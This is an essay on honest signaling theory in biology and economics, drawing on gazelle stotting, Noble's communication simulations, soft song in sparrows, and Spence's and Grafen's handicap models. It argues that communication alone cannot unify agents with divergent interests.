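# Honest Signaling Theory and Why Communication Alone Cannot Unify Agents with Divergent Interests

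## What signals, interests and unification mean, and the argument to be tested

Signaling theory studies when an agent can believe a message from another agent whose interests differ from its own. Economists began it in the 1970s by studying job applicants, and biologists began it at about the same time by studying animal displays. The puzzle in both fields is why so many messages are reliable when the sender knows something the receiver would like to know and could often gain from a false message.

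Fast and slow gazelles both benefit if a cheetah believes they are too fast to catch, because a chase may kill a slow gazelle and tires a fast one. The cheetah wants to know which gazelles really are fast. If gazelles could announce their speed, all of them would claim to be fast, and the cheetah would have no reason to listen. Many gazelles instead stot, which means they spring into the air with all four legs stiff, before and as they flee. The gazelles that African wild dogs choose to hunt tend to stot at lower rates than the ones they pass over, which suggests that stotting indicates physical condition.

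Not everyone reads the leap that way. The zoologist Tim Caro watched Thomson's gazelles stot on more than 200 occasions, usually in response to a cheetah or to Caro. According to Science Frontiers' *How The Cheetah Lost Its Stotts*, Caro thinks that adult gazelles stot to show a cheetah that it has lost the advantage of surprise. Cheetahs do often give up after a stot, but that fits either account, and since wild dogs run their prey down while cheetahs stalk, both accounts may be right. The speed reading is the more useful one here because the temptation to lie is plainer in it. ("Wants" and "believes" are shorthand. For animals they mean only that selection favors whatever raises an animal's fitness, its success in surviving and reproducing.)

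### Signals and cues

The sender is the party that knows something and emits a signal, and the receiver is the party that observes the signal and acts. Stegmann (2013), in *A primer on information and influence in animal communication*, quotes a definition by the biologists John Maynard Smith and David Harper. They define a signal as an act or structure that changes what other organisms do, evolved because of that effect, and works because the receivers' response also evolved. People, firms and software can choose their signals, so for them "evolved or was chosen" replaces "evolved".

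A cue is something a receiver can learn from although it did not arise to inform anyone. A rattlesnake's rattle provides both a signal and a cue. The rattle is a signal because it probably evolved to warn predators off. But its click rate rises with the snake's body temperature, and California ground squirrels become more vigilant when they hear a warm snake, which is more agile and so more dangerous. The click rate is a cue, since the snake gains nothing by revealing its temperature. *The Transition from Animal to Linguistic Communication* (Smit, 2016) adds the reverse case, coercion, in which an act evolved to affect another animal but that animal has no evolved response to it. A shove is the standard example.

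Cues can turn into signals. Smit explains that a dog has to draw back its lips before it bites, so other dogs could learn to flee at the sight of teeth. Baring the teeth then benefited the dog even when it didn't bite. Tomasik, in *How Do Signals Evolve?*, guesses that stotting began in a similar way. Fitter gazelles already jumped more, and cheetahs came to target the ones that jumped less. From then on, a gazelle would gain by jumping more than it needed to, so the honesty of stotting needs an explanation that the honesty of a cue does not.

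### Interests and honesty

Sender and receiver have a conflict of interest when they rank the possible outcomes differently. The conflict is total if one party's ranking is the reverse of the other's, as with two poker players, and partial if they agree about some outcomes. A gazelle and a cheetah have a partial conflict. If the gazelle is fast, both do better without a chase that would fail, but if it is slow, only the cheetah wants the chase.

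All the senders in a population usually want the same response, but the receiver gains by giving it to only some of them. *Honest signalling made simple* (Chisausky, Bergstrom and colleagues) calls those senders "consonant" and the rest "dissonant". The fast gazelle is consonant, as is the hungry chick that begs for food its parent would want it to have anyway. The slow gazelle and the well-fed chick are dissonant. The terms are useful because they locate the conflict in the sender's current state. Two parties can be allies one day and opponents the next without any change in what either wants.

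An honest signal is one that varies with the sender's true state, so that receivers gain on average by responding to it. The word implies nothing about intentions. Stegmann works through a case with red deer stags, which roar at each other before they fight. Suppose a stag's rival is as likely to be weak as strong, that strong stags roar frequently 80% of the time, and that weak ones do so 5% of the time. The stag hears frequent roaring. By Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, the chance that the rival is weak is now

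(0.5 × 0.05) / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.80) ≈ 0.06.

One roaring match lowered the estimate from 50% to 6%. If weak stags managed frequent roaring 40% of the time, the estimate would fall only to 33%, and if they matched the strong ones at 80%, it would stay at 50%. So honesty comes in degrees. *Dishonesty and the handicap principle* makes this point against the handicap principle, the theory that costs keep signals truthful. It argues that stable signals need only be honest on average and that perfect honesty will almost never occur.

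### Equilibrium, and three kinds of it

An equilibrium is a pair of strategies, one for the sender and one for the receiver, such that neither gains by changing strategy alone. The evolutionary version doesn't require anyone to reason. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once nearly all of a population follows it, a rare mutant that does something else leaves fewer offspring. But the biologist Carl Bergstrom told Quanta Magazine (2013) that finding a stable strategy does not tell you whether evolution could ever reach it.

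An example with invented numbers illustrates the kinds of equilibrium that matter. Half the gazelles are slow. A cheetah gains 3 by chasing a slow gazelle and loses 1 by chasing a fast one, so without further information it chases every gazelle and gains an average of 1 per meeting. A slow gazelle loses 10 when chased, and a fast one loses 4. A fast gazelle loses 1 by leaping.

In a separating equilibrium, different types of sender send different signals. Suppose a leap costs a slow gazelle 12 because it loses so much ground. Leaping to avoid a chase would then leave it 2 worse off than being chased. Only fast gazelles leap, and the cheetah chases only those that do not. The loss of 2 is the slow gazelle's cost of cheating, which differs from the equilibrium cost, the 1 that an honest fast gazelle actually loses by leaping.

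In a pooling equilibrium, all types send the same signal, so the receiver learns nothing from it. This can happen in the same population of gazelles and cheetahs. If cheetahs ignore leaps, no gazelle gains by leaping, and if no gazelle leaps, cheetahs have no leaps to respond to. Pooling can occur even without a conflict of interest. As *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* explains, when one state of the world is much more common than the other, evolving populations often settle on the act that suits the common state and never develop a signal, although both parties would benefit from one. The absence of signaling between two agents is therefore poor evidence that their interests conflict.

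A hybrid equilibrium lies in between. The types' signals partly overlap, so a signal gives only partial information about the sender's type. Suppose a slow gazelle loses only 5 by leaping. If cheetahs always spared leapers, every slow gazelle would leap, and cheetahs would then do better to chase leapers too. Neither side gains by changing its behavior when a third of the slow gazelles leap and cheetahs chase half of all leapers. A slow gazelle then loses 10 whether it leaps or not, and a cheetah breaks even by chasing leapers.

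| Equilibrium | Who leaps | Whom the cheetah chases | Chance that a leaper is fast | Cheetah's average gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pooling | No gazelle | Every gazelle | No leapers to judge | 1 |
| Separating | All the fast, none of the slow | Only those that do not leap | 100% | 1.5 |
| Hybrid | All the fast, a third of the slow | All that do not leap, half of those that do | 75% | 1 |

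Information can pass between two parties without benefiting both, as the last column shows. In the hybrid case, a leap raises the chance that a gazelle is fast from 50% to 75%, but the fast gazelles get all the benefit, and the cheetah does no better than if it had ignored leaps.

Kane and Zollman (2015), in *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories*, study the same pattern in a model of a child that begs from a parent. Some children beg only when in need and others always beg, while some parents give to a child that begs and others never give. Animal mimicry is similar. Casey, Massey and Mishra (2020), in *How Signaling Games Explain Mimicry at Many Levels*, describe harmless species that copy the warning colors of toxic ones. The copying protects them while they are rare, but as they multiply, the colors become a less reliable warning and predators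 gain more from learning to tell the harmless species from the toxic ones.

### Exchanging information, coordinating and unifying

People often use "communication" for three different achievements, and the argument depends on keeping them apart.

Agents exchange information when a signal changes a receiver's estimate of something. When the stags roar, the challenger learns that it would lose and walks away, but both stags still want the same females.

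Agents coordinate when they choose actions that fit together. *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers* sets out the simplest model. A sender sees the state of the world and sends a signal, and a receiver then picks an act. Both get a payoff of 1 if the act suits the state and 0 if it does not. The signals have no built-in meaning, so the agents' only problem is to settle on a code. Their goals are already identical before they send any signals. Agents can also coordinate when their goals differ. For example, two drivers who meet in a narrow lane would each prefer the other to reverse, but each would rather reverse than crash.

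Unification is the change by which several agents come to act for one set of goals. A rough test is whether any member could still gain by misleading another without being caught. In a fully unified group, no member could. A weak stag could gain this way, and so could a driver who pretends to have a broken reverse gear.

Accounts of how groups form often move from one of these to the next without marking the step. *Similar environments but diverse fates*, a paper on budding yeast, proposes a sequence for the origin of multicellular life. Cells first responded to their surroundings, then metabolic by-products became signals between neighbors, and finally those signals organized the colony into regions with different fates. This is a plausible account of coordination, but it does not explain why a cell in a region with poor prospects would cooperate. The reason may be something other than the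 signals, such as common ancestry. *Key Invariants in the Evolution of Sociality Across Taxa* treats communication as fundamental to the emergence of social behavior, but it counts competitive as well as cooperative interactions as social, so communication in this sense includes signals between rivals.

### The argument

The argument against unification by communication alone has three premises.

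1. Senders send what it pays them to send.
2. Receivers heed only what it pays them, on average, to heed.
3. A better channel changes neither payoff.
4. Therefore a better channel alone does not unify agents whose interests differ.

"Better" means faster, clearer or wider. A channel's width is its capacity, which is the most information it can carry, whatever the parties choose to send. The last step relies on the definition of unification. If each agent still gains and loses by the same outcomes, the number of sets of goals has not changed.

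Biologists largely agree on the opening premises, and Chisausky and colleagues state both almost in these words. Billings and Blumstein (2018) quote the biologists William Searcy and Stephen Nowicki as saying that a signal has value to a receiver only as information for choosing its own best response. Smit adds that neither side can lose for long, because selection would favor individuals on the losing side that behaved differently. The words "on average" matter, though, because receivers can go on falling for a false message if the true one is common enough. For example, an anglerfish dangles a lure that looks like food, and other fish keep approaching it. Chisausky and colleagues explain that anglerfish are so rare compared with real food that a fish that avoided everything of that shape would do worse.

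Most of the dispute is about premise 3. It seems obvious for the gazelle, because transmitting "I am fast" more clearly does not remove the conflict between predator and prey. But a wider channel can carry more than assertions, such as a recording of yesterday's sprint, a promise made in front of witnesses, or enough messages over time to give the sender a reputation worth protecting. People may also come to care about someone they talk to. A defender of the argument can reply that communication succeeds in all these cases because of evidence, penalties or affection, and that the channel only made these possible. The reply is fair, but if every success of communication is credited to something else, no observation could ever count against the argument. To keep it testable, one has to name the supporting factor in advance, remove it while leaving the channel unchanged, and see whether the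 communication fails.

### Three strengths of the conclusion

People who accept the argument take quite different things from it.

The strongest reading of the argument, here called the silence claim, is that no information passes between agents in conflict. One sound case of opponents informing each other would refute it, provided their interests did not coincide on the matter they were signaling about.

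A more moderate reading, the support claim, is that information passes only to the extent that something other than the channel supports it. That support could come from shared interests, the cost of cheating, penalties for liars, or evidence that the sender can withhold but not falsify. Informative messages between parties in conflict would count against the claim if none of these were present, especially if the messages were cheap talk, meaning that they are free to send, bind no one and cannot be checked.

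The third claim, the fixed-goals claim, is that communication never changes what agents want. It is logically independent of the other two. Two agents might exchange perfectly reliable information for years and keep their separate goals, or unreliable flattery might change what a listener cares about. The sections below test all three claims on animals, pregnancy, cancer, firms, human groups and groups of AI agents.

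Zack Davis's short essay *Communication Requires Common Interests or Differential Signal Costs* states the support claim compactly. Davis starts by distinguishing perception from communication. Only the observer needs special equipment to see a rock, but communication requires a sender and a receiver who are both adapted to a shared code, and someone has to maintain that code. They can find a code by trial and error if their interests agree, but this process breaks down if the sender would benefit from misleading the receiver. Davis writes that a gazelle and a cheetah with a telegraph wire between them would have nothing to say to each other, because any gazelle would send the message that it is too fast to catch, so no cheetah would bother to learn Morse code. A gazelle can still communicate with a stiff-legged leap, because weak gazelles cannot leap as high.

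Following the biologists Michael Lachmann, Szabolcs Számadó and Carl Bergstrom, Davis argues that opponents can communicate in words that are not themselves costly, as long as departing from the code is costly. Punishment by other people can supply that cost. Davis expects this to work better where somebody can verify the facts.

Davis's essay overreaches in claiming that a language in which most sentences were lies is impossible because nobody could learn what the words meant. Suppose rocks come in ten equally common colors, and speakers name the right one 40% of the time and otherwise pick a wrong one at random. Most descriptions are false, yet hearing "red" raises the chance that the rock is red from 10% to 40%, so a listener could learn the language and benefit from it. A code fails when lying destroys the correlation between word and fact, and how much lying that takes depends on which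 lies the speakers choose. This correction does not undermine the support claim. The essay also does not address whether the parties' interests change while they talk.

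## Signals as manipulation: the arms race between senders and receivers

Biologists did not always assume that senders send whatever signals benefit them. In 1978 Richard Dawkins and John Krebs published "Animal signals: Information or manipulation?", which attacked what they called the classical view in ethology, the study of animal behavior. On that view, as Searcy and Nowicki describe it in *The Evolution of Animal Communication* (2005), senders evolved to make their inner state easy to read, receivers evolved to predict from it what the sender would do next, and both gained from clear signals. Dawkins and Krebs quoted the ethologist Niko Tinbergen, who had written in 1964 that receivers respond to signals in a way that promotes the welfare of the species.

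Dawkins and Krebs objected that selection favors whatever helps an individual's own survival and reproduction, so cooperation between sender and receiver needs a special explanation. Hurd (2010), in *Honest Signaling*, uses an auction to illustrate the problem. If the animal willing to escalate furthest wins a contest, an animal that truthfully announces its limit lets its opponent win by going slightly further. Dawkins and Krebs therefore proposed that a signal is an attempt to make the receiver do something that benefits the sender. They wrote, "If information is shared at all it is likely to be false information".

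The ethologist Robert Hinde replied that Dawkins and Krebs had attacked a straw man. Ethologists had stressed that a displaying animal often wavers between attack and retreat, and such an animal can't tell others what it will do next. Searcy and Nowicki grant that Tinbergen sometimes explained behavior by its advantage to the individual, but they think the criticism discredited the cooperative view, regardless of who had held it. Some early evidence also favored Dawkins and Krebs. In 1979, Peter Caryl reviewed birds' threat displays and found that few preceded an attack more than half the time. According to Hurd, later reviewers found that the displays do predict escalation, though not well.

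The 1978 account did not explain why receivers would keep responding to signals that are of no use to them. *An evolutionary perspective on testimony and argumentation* (2001) contrasts that account with the philosopher Thomas Reid's view that people are naturally disposed to tell the truth and to believe what others tell them, and calls both positions too extreme.

### The 1984 revision

Six years later, Krebs and Dawkins (1984) added the receiver to their account. *Animal signals* begins with mind-reading, their term for using cues to predict what another animal will do. A dog that flees when a rival bares its teeth is mind-reading, and this response gives the rival "a key with which he can unlock the other's nervous system". Even a rival too weak to fight can drive the dog away by baring its teeth.

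Receivers that flee from every bluff lose food and mates, so selection favors those that need more convincing. Krebs and Dawkins call this reluctance sales resistance. Senders that also growl, raise their hair or stare then do better than those that only show their teeth. Receivers in turn become even harder to convince, and displays become more elaborate.

Some receivers gain by being persuaded. A pack hunter may call for help with prey too large for one animal, and a bee may direct its closely related hive-mates to nectar. These receivers have no reason to resist, so the sender has no reason to put more effort into the signal than it takes to be noticed. Krebs and Dawkins expected such signals to become "conspiratorial whispers". They predicted loud, repetitive and costly signals where interests conflict, and quiet ones that take little effort where interests agree. They added that biologists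 may have overestimated how common loud signals are, because human observers easily miss the whispers.

A signal can be costly just because it has to reach its audience, so the costly, repetitive display that *Sex and Language as Pretend-Play* treats as a sign of manipulation and conflict can also occur without them. Cronk (2005), in *The application of animal signaling theory to human phenomena*, separates efficacy costs, which a sender incurs to get the message across, from strategic costs, which it incurs to be believed. Hurd points out that warning colors are often extravagant, even though a toxic insect and a bird have little conflict, since neither gains if the bird takes a bite. A test of whether conflict produces costly, repetitive signals therefore has to vary the conflict while holding the difficulty of being noticed constant, which is easier in a simulation than in the field.

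### Noble's simulations

*Cooperation, Conflict and the Evolution of Communication* (Noble, 1999) turns Krebs and Dawkins's verbal argument into a series of models. In the simplest, the world is in a "high" state half the time, for example because the sender has found food, and in a "low" state otherwise. Only the sender knows which. It can signal, at a cost *C*<sub>S</sub>, or stay silent. The receiver can respond, at a cost *C*<sub>R</sub>, or do nothing. A response in the low state gives neither of them anything. A response in the high state gives the sender *P*<sub>S</sub> and the receiver *P*<sub>R</sub>, and Noble says that their interests conflict when one of these payoffs is positive and the other negative.

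Suppose every agent signals only in the high state and responds only to signals. If agents play both roles equally often, each is the sender in a high-state game a quarter of the time and the receiver in one another quarter, so its average payoff per game is

(*P*<sub>S</sub> − *C*<sub>S</sub> + *P*<sub>R</sub> − *C*<sub>R</sub>) / 4.

Noble shows that this arrangement is evolutionarily stable if *P*<sub>S</sub> > *C*<sub>S</sub> > 0 and *P*<sub>R</sub> > *C*<sub>R</sub> > 0. Each party's payoff must exceed its own cost.

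Noble then let the strategies evolve. In each generation, 100 agents played 500 games, and agents with higher scores left more offspring. Both costs were 1, and each payoff took every whole-number value from −5 to 5, giving 121 combinations. Noble ran each combination for 500 generations, 25 times from an honest population and 25 times from a silent one. Populations did not end up communicating at any combination where interests conflicted, whether they started honest or silent.

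Shared interests did not always produce signaling either. In populations that started silent, signaling evolved when the receiver's payoff, *P*<sub>R</sub>, was 2 but not when it was higher. A receiver that responds every time loses 1 per game and collects *P*<sub>R</sub> in half of them, so when *P*<sub>R</sub> is above 2 it gains on average without any information. Senders then get a response whether or not they signal, so they have no reason to signal.

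To allow for an arms race, Noble added a loud signal that reduced the sender's payoff by twice as much as the soft one. The loud signal never lasted. Suppose senders use only the loud signal and receivers ignore the soft one. A mutant receiver that also responds to soft signals does no worse, because nobody is sending any, so such receivers can become common by chance. Senders then gain by switching to the soft signal. Adding still louder signals does not change the result.

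A final version let the cost of a signal vary continuously and gave each receiver a threshold, the least costly signal it would respond to. Stable communication again evolved only where both parties gained, but the cost of the signals now depended on the receiver's payoff. With the sender's payoff fixed at 5, signals were most costly when the receiver's payoff was about 1, which barely covered the cost of responding. As the receiver's payoff rose, signal costs and thresholds fell. The costly signals weren't left over from the starting conditions, because the honest populations had started with signals that cost 1, and the average cost rose from there for all but the highest receiver payoffs. Noble concludes that hype and whispers both evolve, but within the region where both sides gain. One prediction is that chicks should beg more loudly from their fathers than from their mothers in species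 where the male caring for them is often not their biological father.

The finding about conflict is weaker than it looks, because the payoffs nearly guarantee it. When *P*<sub>R</sub> is negative, responding hurts the receiver in both states, so no message could be worth heeding. Senders in the low state don't care what the receiver does, so no sender has a reason to lie. The cheetah faces a different problem, because slow gazelles also want to be spared. Noble tested that case with a variant where senders want a response in both states, and communication almost completely broke down. Noble then made the penalty for signaling five times as large in the low state, a version of the handicap idea proposed by the biologist Amotz Zahavi, and most of the communication returned. The support claim predicts this result, since the channel was the same in both runs and only the penalty for cheating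 differed.

Two other variants did produce costly manipulation. In one, receivers earned a bonus for keeping a low threshold, as if the same sense also helped them find food. Senders could then get responses that gave receivers a net loss in the signaling game, and the costliest signals evolved under these conditions. Low thresholds still benefited receivers overall, just as approaching apparent prey benefits fish even though it is sometimes an anglerfish's lure. In the other variant, receivers' thresholds mutated at a tenth of the usual rate, and senders with a lot to gain exploited them. Noble could not fully explain this result, because average thresholds under conflict were about as high as in the original model.

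So an arms race needs receivers that cannot adapt quickly or have some other reason not to. Enquist, Arak and colleagues (2002) think such conditions are common. They argue that evolution is often out of equilibrium and that the strategies biologists observe are stages in a race. If they are right, the premise that receivers respond only to signals that benefit them describes the direction of selection, and at any given moment many receivers may be worse off for responding.

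### The quiet threat

Searcy and Nowicki class the interests of two rivals fighting over territory as directly opposed, since whatever one wins the other loses. Under the 1984 prediction, their most threatening signal should therefore be loud and take a lot of effort to produce.

The ordinary song of a male song sparrow, a common North American bird, carries across several territories. When a rival comes close, he may switch to soft song, which is 10 to 30 decibels quieter and which other birds generally cannot hear from more than 10 to 20 meters away. *Is bird song a reliable signal of aggressive intent?* (Searcy, Anderson and Nowicki, 2008) defends a simple way to test which signals predict an attack, which is to provoke a male, record what he does, and then give him something to attack. In the first such test with song sparrows, researchers played song on each male's territory for a minute,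 recorded him for five minutes and then presented a stuffed song sparrow. Of 95 males, 20 attacked it. In the minute before an attack, soft song was the only kind of singing that predicted it; song rate and matching the intruder's song did not. During the earlier five minutes, not even soft song predicted who would attack, so it is a reliable warning only shortly before an attack.

Soft song predicts attack in other species too. *Quiet violence* tested 93 Savannah sparrows, a species not known to sing softly, and 23 attacked. The birds unexpectedly did sing softly, and the number of soft songs predicted attack. A review, *Quiet threats*, concludes that in many birds the best predictors of attack are quiet sounds that seem easy to make and to fake.

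The leading explanation for why timid males don't bluff with soft song is retaliation. On this account, rivals respond more aggressively to soft song, so a bluffer risks a fight he would lose. Anderson, Nowicki and Searcy (2007), in *Soft song in song sparrows*, tested this and found no extra aggression. Templeton, Akçay and colleagues (2012), in *Soft song is a reliable signal of aggressive intent in song sparrows*, suspected that the method had hidden the effect. The earlier test had used no stuffed bird, so the males had nothing to attack. It had also simulated an intruder inside the territory, which may provoke a male so strongly that the type of song makes little difference.

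Templeton and colleagues lured 18 males in a Seattle park to a stuffed bird by playing song at 80 decibels. For the next ten minutes they either continued at 80 decibels or switched to soft song at 60, which has a tenth of the amplitude. Each male received both treatments, on different days. During soft song the males spent more time within half a meter of the stuffed bird, waved their wings more (another threat), and sang a larger share of their own songs softly. Four males attacked under both treatments, four attacked only during soft song, and none attacked only during loud song. The difference in attacks is weak evidence by itself, because a four-to-none split in either direction would happen by chance one time in eight. But the males responded more aggressively to soft song on every measure, and *Quiet threats* reports experimental support for retaliation in several species.

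Some bluffing persists. Soft song is honest on average, but *When honesty and cheating pay off* describes individual birds that use it more than their aggressiveness warrants and others that use it less.

Retaliation explains why rivals can believe soft song, but not why the song is soft. One popular explanation is that a male sings softly so that predators and other males won't eavesdrop on his threat. If so, the 1984 prediction would need only a small amendment, because conflict would still favor loud signals except where third parties make them dangerous.

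The idea that birds sing softly to avoid eavesdroppers has done badly in tests on song sparrows. Searcy and Nowicki (2006), in *Signal interception and the use of soft song in aggressive interactions*, played alarm calls to males during disputes to suggest that a predator was near. The males sang a smaller share of their songs softly, although the hypothesis predicts a larger share. In a second experiment, the researchers removed territory owners and simulated disputes with two loudspeakers. Other males intruded more often when the simulated owner answered in soft song than when he answered loudly. Niederhauser, DuBois and colleagues (2018), in *A test of the eavesdropping avoidance hypothesis*, tested whether the structure of soft song makes it fade faster. They played different songs at equal volume and recorded them at five distances, at two heights and in two habitats. Soft song carried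 as well as ordinary song, and slightly better when they played everything quietly. They note that low volume might be enough to keep a song private, whatever its structure.

Third parties do affect which song benefits a male, but in this species the experiments suggest that they add to the disadvantages of singing softly. Ordinary song warns other males to keep out, and a male that lowers his voice to threaten one rival partly gives up that protection. The appeal to eavesdroppers therefore doesn't rescue the prediction, and *Quiet threats* still treats the softness of soft song as unexplained.

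Hurd suggests a different defense of Krebs and Dawkins: two rivals have more in common than it seems, because each wants to win but both would rather avoid a dangerous fight. Soft song would then be a kind of whisper. But the whisper theory requires receivers that are eager to be persuaded, and the receivers of soft song aren't. Some of them attack the singer. Soft song refutes the simple rule that sharper conflict makes signals louder and more demanding to produce. It leaves open a weaker rule about the total burden on the signaler, because a soft singer still risks a fight. It also counts against the silence claim, since a rival learns something true from an opponent that is about to attack it.

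### Signals that wear out

In an arms race, signals can lose their value and give way to others instead of getting bigger. *The Co-evolution of Costly Signaling and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Abolhasani, Moghimi-Araghi and Salahshour, 2026) simulates such a race among 1,800 agents. Each agent inherits a tendency to send some of 100 signals more than others, and a rule listing which signals it will cooperate with. The signals have no fixed meaning, reveal no hidden quality and cost between 0 and 0.5. In each generation, the agents meet once in random pairs. Both send a signal, and each then cooperates or defects according to what the other sent. Agents that earn more leave more offspring, with occasional mutations.

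The researchers tried three standard games. The table gives an agent's payoffs and how much the agent gains by cooperating rather than defecting when its partner cooperates with probability *x*.

| Game | Both cooperate | Cooperate with a defector | Defect on a cooperator | Both defect | Gain from cooperating | Result in the simulation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 | −1 − *x* | Some cooperation, more defection |
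| Snowdrift | 3 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 1 − 3*x* | Some cooperation, more defection |
| Stag Hunt | 5 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3*x* − 1 | Nearly all cooperate |

Cooperation is expected in Snowdrift, because cooperators do better than defectors when fewer than a third of partners cooperate. In the Stag Hunt, they do better when more than a third cooperate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defectors always do better, yet some cooperation survived.

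Abolhasani and colleagues trace this to new signals, which tend to attract the most cooperation soon after they appear. Offspring inherit their parent's signals and response rule, so a signal's early users can include many agents that cooperate with one another. A defector that sends the same signal gets a payoff of 5 from each cooperator it meets. Defectors using the signal multiply until cooperating with its senders is no longer worthwhile, and the population moves on to another signal. In the Stag Hunt, where exploiting a cooperator yields a lower payoff than cooperating with it, the population instead settled on a narrow range of low-cost signals.

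The researchers checked this explanation with simplified equations. When the equations left out any link between the signals agents send and how they respond, cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma collapsed. It survived when the researchers added a bonus for cooperating with rare signals. They set the bonus at 1.4, which exceeds the loss of 1 + *x* from cooperating as long as *x* is below 0.4. A bonus of that size would therefore be enough, but they assumed it rather than deriving it from inheritance.

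These results fit the 1984 theory's prediction that signals become whispers when there is little conflict, since the game with the least conflict ended with the least costly signals. They only partly fit its prediction that conflict leads to escalation. Where conflict persisted, successful signals attracted exploiters and lost their value, but the replacements did not become steadily more costly. The model could not have produced unlimited escalation anyway, because the cost of a signal was capped at 0.5.

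In another version of the simulation, agents occupied a grid and played only with their neighbors. Each new agent descended from the previous occupant of its square or from one of that occupant's neighbors. Cooperation rose substantially in both the Prisoner's Dilemma and Snowdrift. The number of signals and the range of their costs were unchanged, but agents now mostly met others that shared their local code and often their ancestry.

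## What keeps costly signals honest: handicaps or trade-offs

In Noble's simulations, communication between parties with different interests mostly returned once a false signal cost five times as much as a true one. Biologists have argued since the 1970s about why a cost would have that effect. One camp holds that an honest sender proves its quality by bearing the cost. The other holds that only a dishonest sender's potential loss matters, and that an honest signal may cost its sender nothing.

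### Zahavi's test and Spence's diploma

Zahavi (1975), in *Mate Selection*, asked why peahens prefer peacocks with enormous tails. A long tail makes a male easier for predators to see and probably slower to escape. Zahavi proposed that females prefer long tails for that reason, because a male that survives with one has passed a test. Suppose half the young males are robust and half are frail, and that 60% of the robust ones and 10% of the frail ones survive with a long tail. Six in seven of the long-tailed survivors are then robust. A female that picks one gets a handicapped mate, and her sons may also be less fit for survival, but she can be fairly sure of her mate's quality. Zahavi assumed that she has no easier way to judge it, and he presented the peacock and his other cases as possibilities he had not proved.

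Zahavi later extended the claim, holding that signals evolve under a special kind of selection that favors waste, and that this "handicap principle" explains all communication. Számadó, Zachar and Penn (2025), in *A general signalling theory*, quote his later view that "by wasting one proves conclusively that one has enough assets to waste and more".

Economists had arrived at signaling separately, two years before Zahavi's paper. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, considers an employer who cannot tell how productive an applicant will be. Some applicants produce 1 and the others produce 2. Education makes nobody more productive in this model, but *y* units of it cost the less productive applicants *y* and the more productive ones only *y*/2, counting time and effort as well as money. Say the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y*\* units and 1 to everyone else. The less productive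 applicants skip education if 1 > 2 − *y*\*, and the more productive ones get it if 2 − *y*\*/2 > 1. Both conditions hold when

1 < *y*\* < 2.

Any requirement in this range sorts the applicants perfectly. Raising it from 1.1 to 1.9 costs the productive applicants another 0.4 each and gives the employer no further information. The signal can leave every applicant worse off. If a fifth of them are less productive, an employer who couldn't tell them apart would pay everyone the average, 1.8. With the signal, the less productive get 1, and the more productive get 2 but spend more than 0.5 of it on education. The employer gains nothing from the signal, because it pays people what they are worth on average in either case.

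The critical assumption in Spence's model is that education costs productive people less. This difference, rather than the expense itself, makes a diploma convincing. If education cost everyone the same, all applicants would choose the same amount and the employer could not tell them apart.

### Grafen's model

Many biologists rejected the handicap idea until Grafen (1990), in *Biological Signals as Handicaps*, gave it a mathematical form. In Grafen's example, each male has a true quality *q*, between 0 and 1, which females cannot see. He advertises at a level *a*, which could be the length of a tail, and females infer from it that his quality is *p*. His fitness is

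*w* = *p*<sup>*r*</sup> · *q*<sup>*a*</sup>.

The first factor is his number of mates if he survives, and *r* measures how strongly females favor the males they rate highly. The second factor, *q*<sup>*a*</sup>, is his chance of survival. Since *q* is less than 1, more advertising always lowers this chance, and by a larger proportion when *q* is small.

Let *P*(*a*) be the quality that females infer from advertising at level *a*. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

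ln *w* = *r* ln *P*(*a*) + *a* ln *q*.

At a male's best level, a little more advertising neither raises nor lowers this sum, so its derivative is zero:

*r* *P*′(*a*)/*P*(*a*) + ln *q* = 0.

Females do best when they infer correctly, which means that *P*(*a*) = *q* for the males that advertise at *a*. Replacing *q* with *P* gives

*P*′/(*P* ln *P*) = −1/*r*.

The left side is the derivative of ln(−ln *P*), so that quantity falls in a straight line as *a* rises. The line begins with the worst male, of quality *q*<sub>0</sub>, who advertises at the minimum level *a*<sub>0</sub> because there is nobody below him to outdo. Therefore ln(ln *q* / ln *q*<sub>0</sub>) = −(*a* − *a*<sub>0</sub>)/*r*, or

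*a*(*q*) = *a*<sub>0</sub> − *r* ln(ln *q* / ln *q*<sub>0</sub>).

If *a*<sub>0</sub> = 2, *q*<sub>0</sub> = 0.2 and *r* = 3, the ratio of the logarithms for a male of quality 0.4 is 0.569. The logarithm of that ratio is −0.563, so he advertises at 2 + 1.69 = 3.69. The table compares him with the worst male at both advertising levels.

| Male's true quality | Advertising level | Quality females infer | Mates, *p*³ | Survival, *q*<sup>*a*</sup> | Fitness |
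| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 2 (honest) | 0.2 | 0.008 | 0.040 | 0.00032 |
| 0.2 | 3.69 (exaggerated) | 0.4 | 0.064 | 0.0026 | 0.00017 |
| 0.4 | 2 (understated) | 0.2 | 0.008 | 0.160 | 0.00128 |
| 0.4 | 3.69 (honest) | 0.4 | 0.064 | 0.034 | 0.00218 |

Raising the signal from 2 to 3.69 gives either male eight times as many mates. It also cuts the stronger male's chance of survival to about a fifth of what it was and the weaker male's to about a fifteenth, so the stronger male's fitness rises while the weaker male's falls by almost half.

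The same reasoning rules out smaller exaggerations. Once females follow the rule *P*(*a*), a little more advertising changes ln *w* at the rate ln *q* − ln *P*(*a*). This is positive when females underrate the male and negative when they overrate him, so every male does best where they rate him correctly.

Grafen also proved the general result that if better males advertise more and the system is stable, then extra advertising must carry a cost, and this cost must be lower for better males relative to the gain from a better rating. He took this to vindicate Zahavi and concluded that persuasive signaling "necessarily involves waste, as only costs enforce honesty".

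### What honest senders pay and what liars would lose

The stronger male's display in the table cuts his chance of survival from 0.16 to 0.034, which is his equilibrium cost. The weaker male's cost of cheating is the fall in his fitness from 0.00032 to 0.00017. Only this second cost gives the weaker male a reason not to exaggerate.

In the first section's gazelle example, a chase costs a slow gazelle 10 and a fast one 4, so leaping can distinguish them if a leap costs the slow gazelle more than 10 and the fast one less than 4. The fast gazelle's leap could cost it nothing, or even benefit it by giving it a better view of the cheetah, and the slow gazelle would still do better not to leap. An equilibrium cost is therefore not necessary for honesty. It isn't sufficient either, because if a leap cost every gazelle 3, both kinds would leap to avoid a chase, and the cheetah would have no reason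 to spare leapers.

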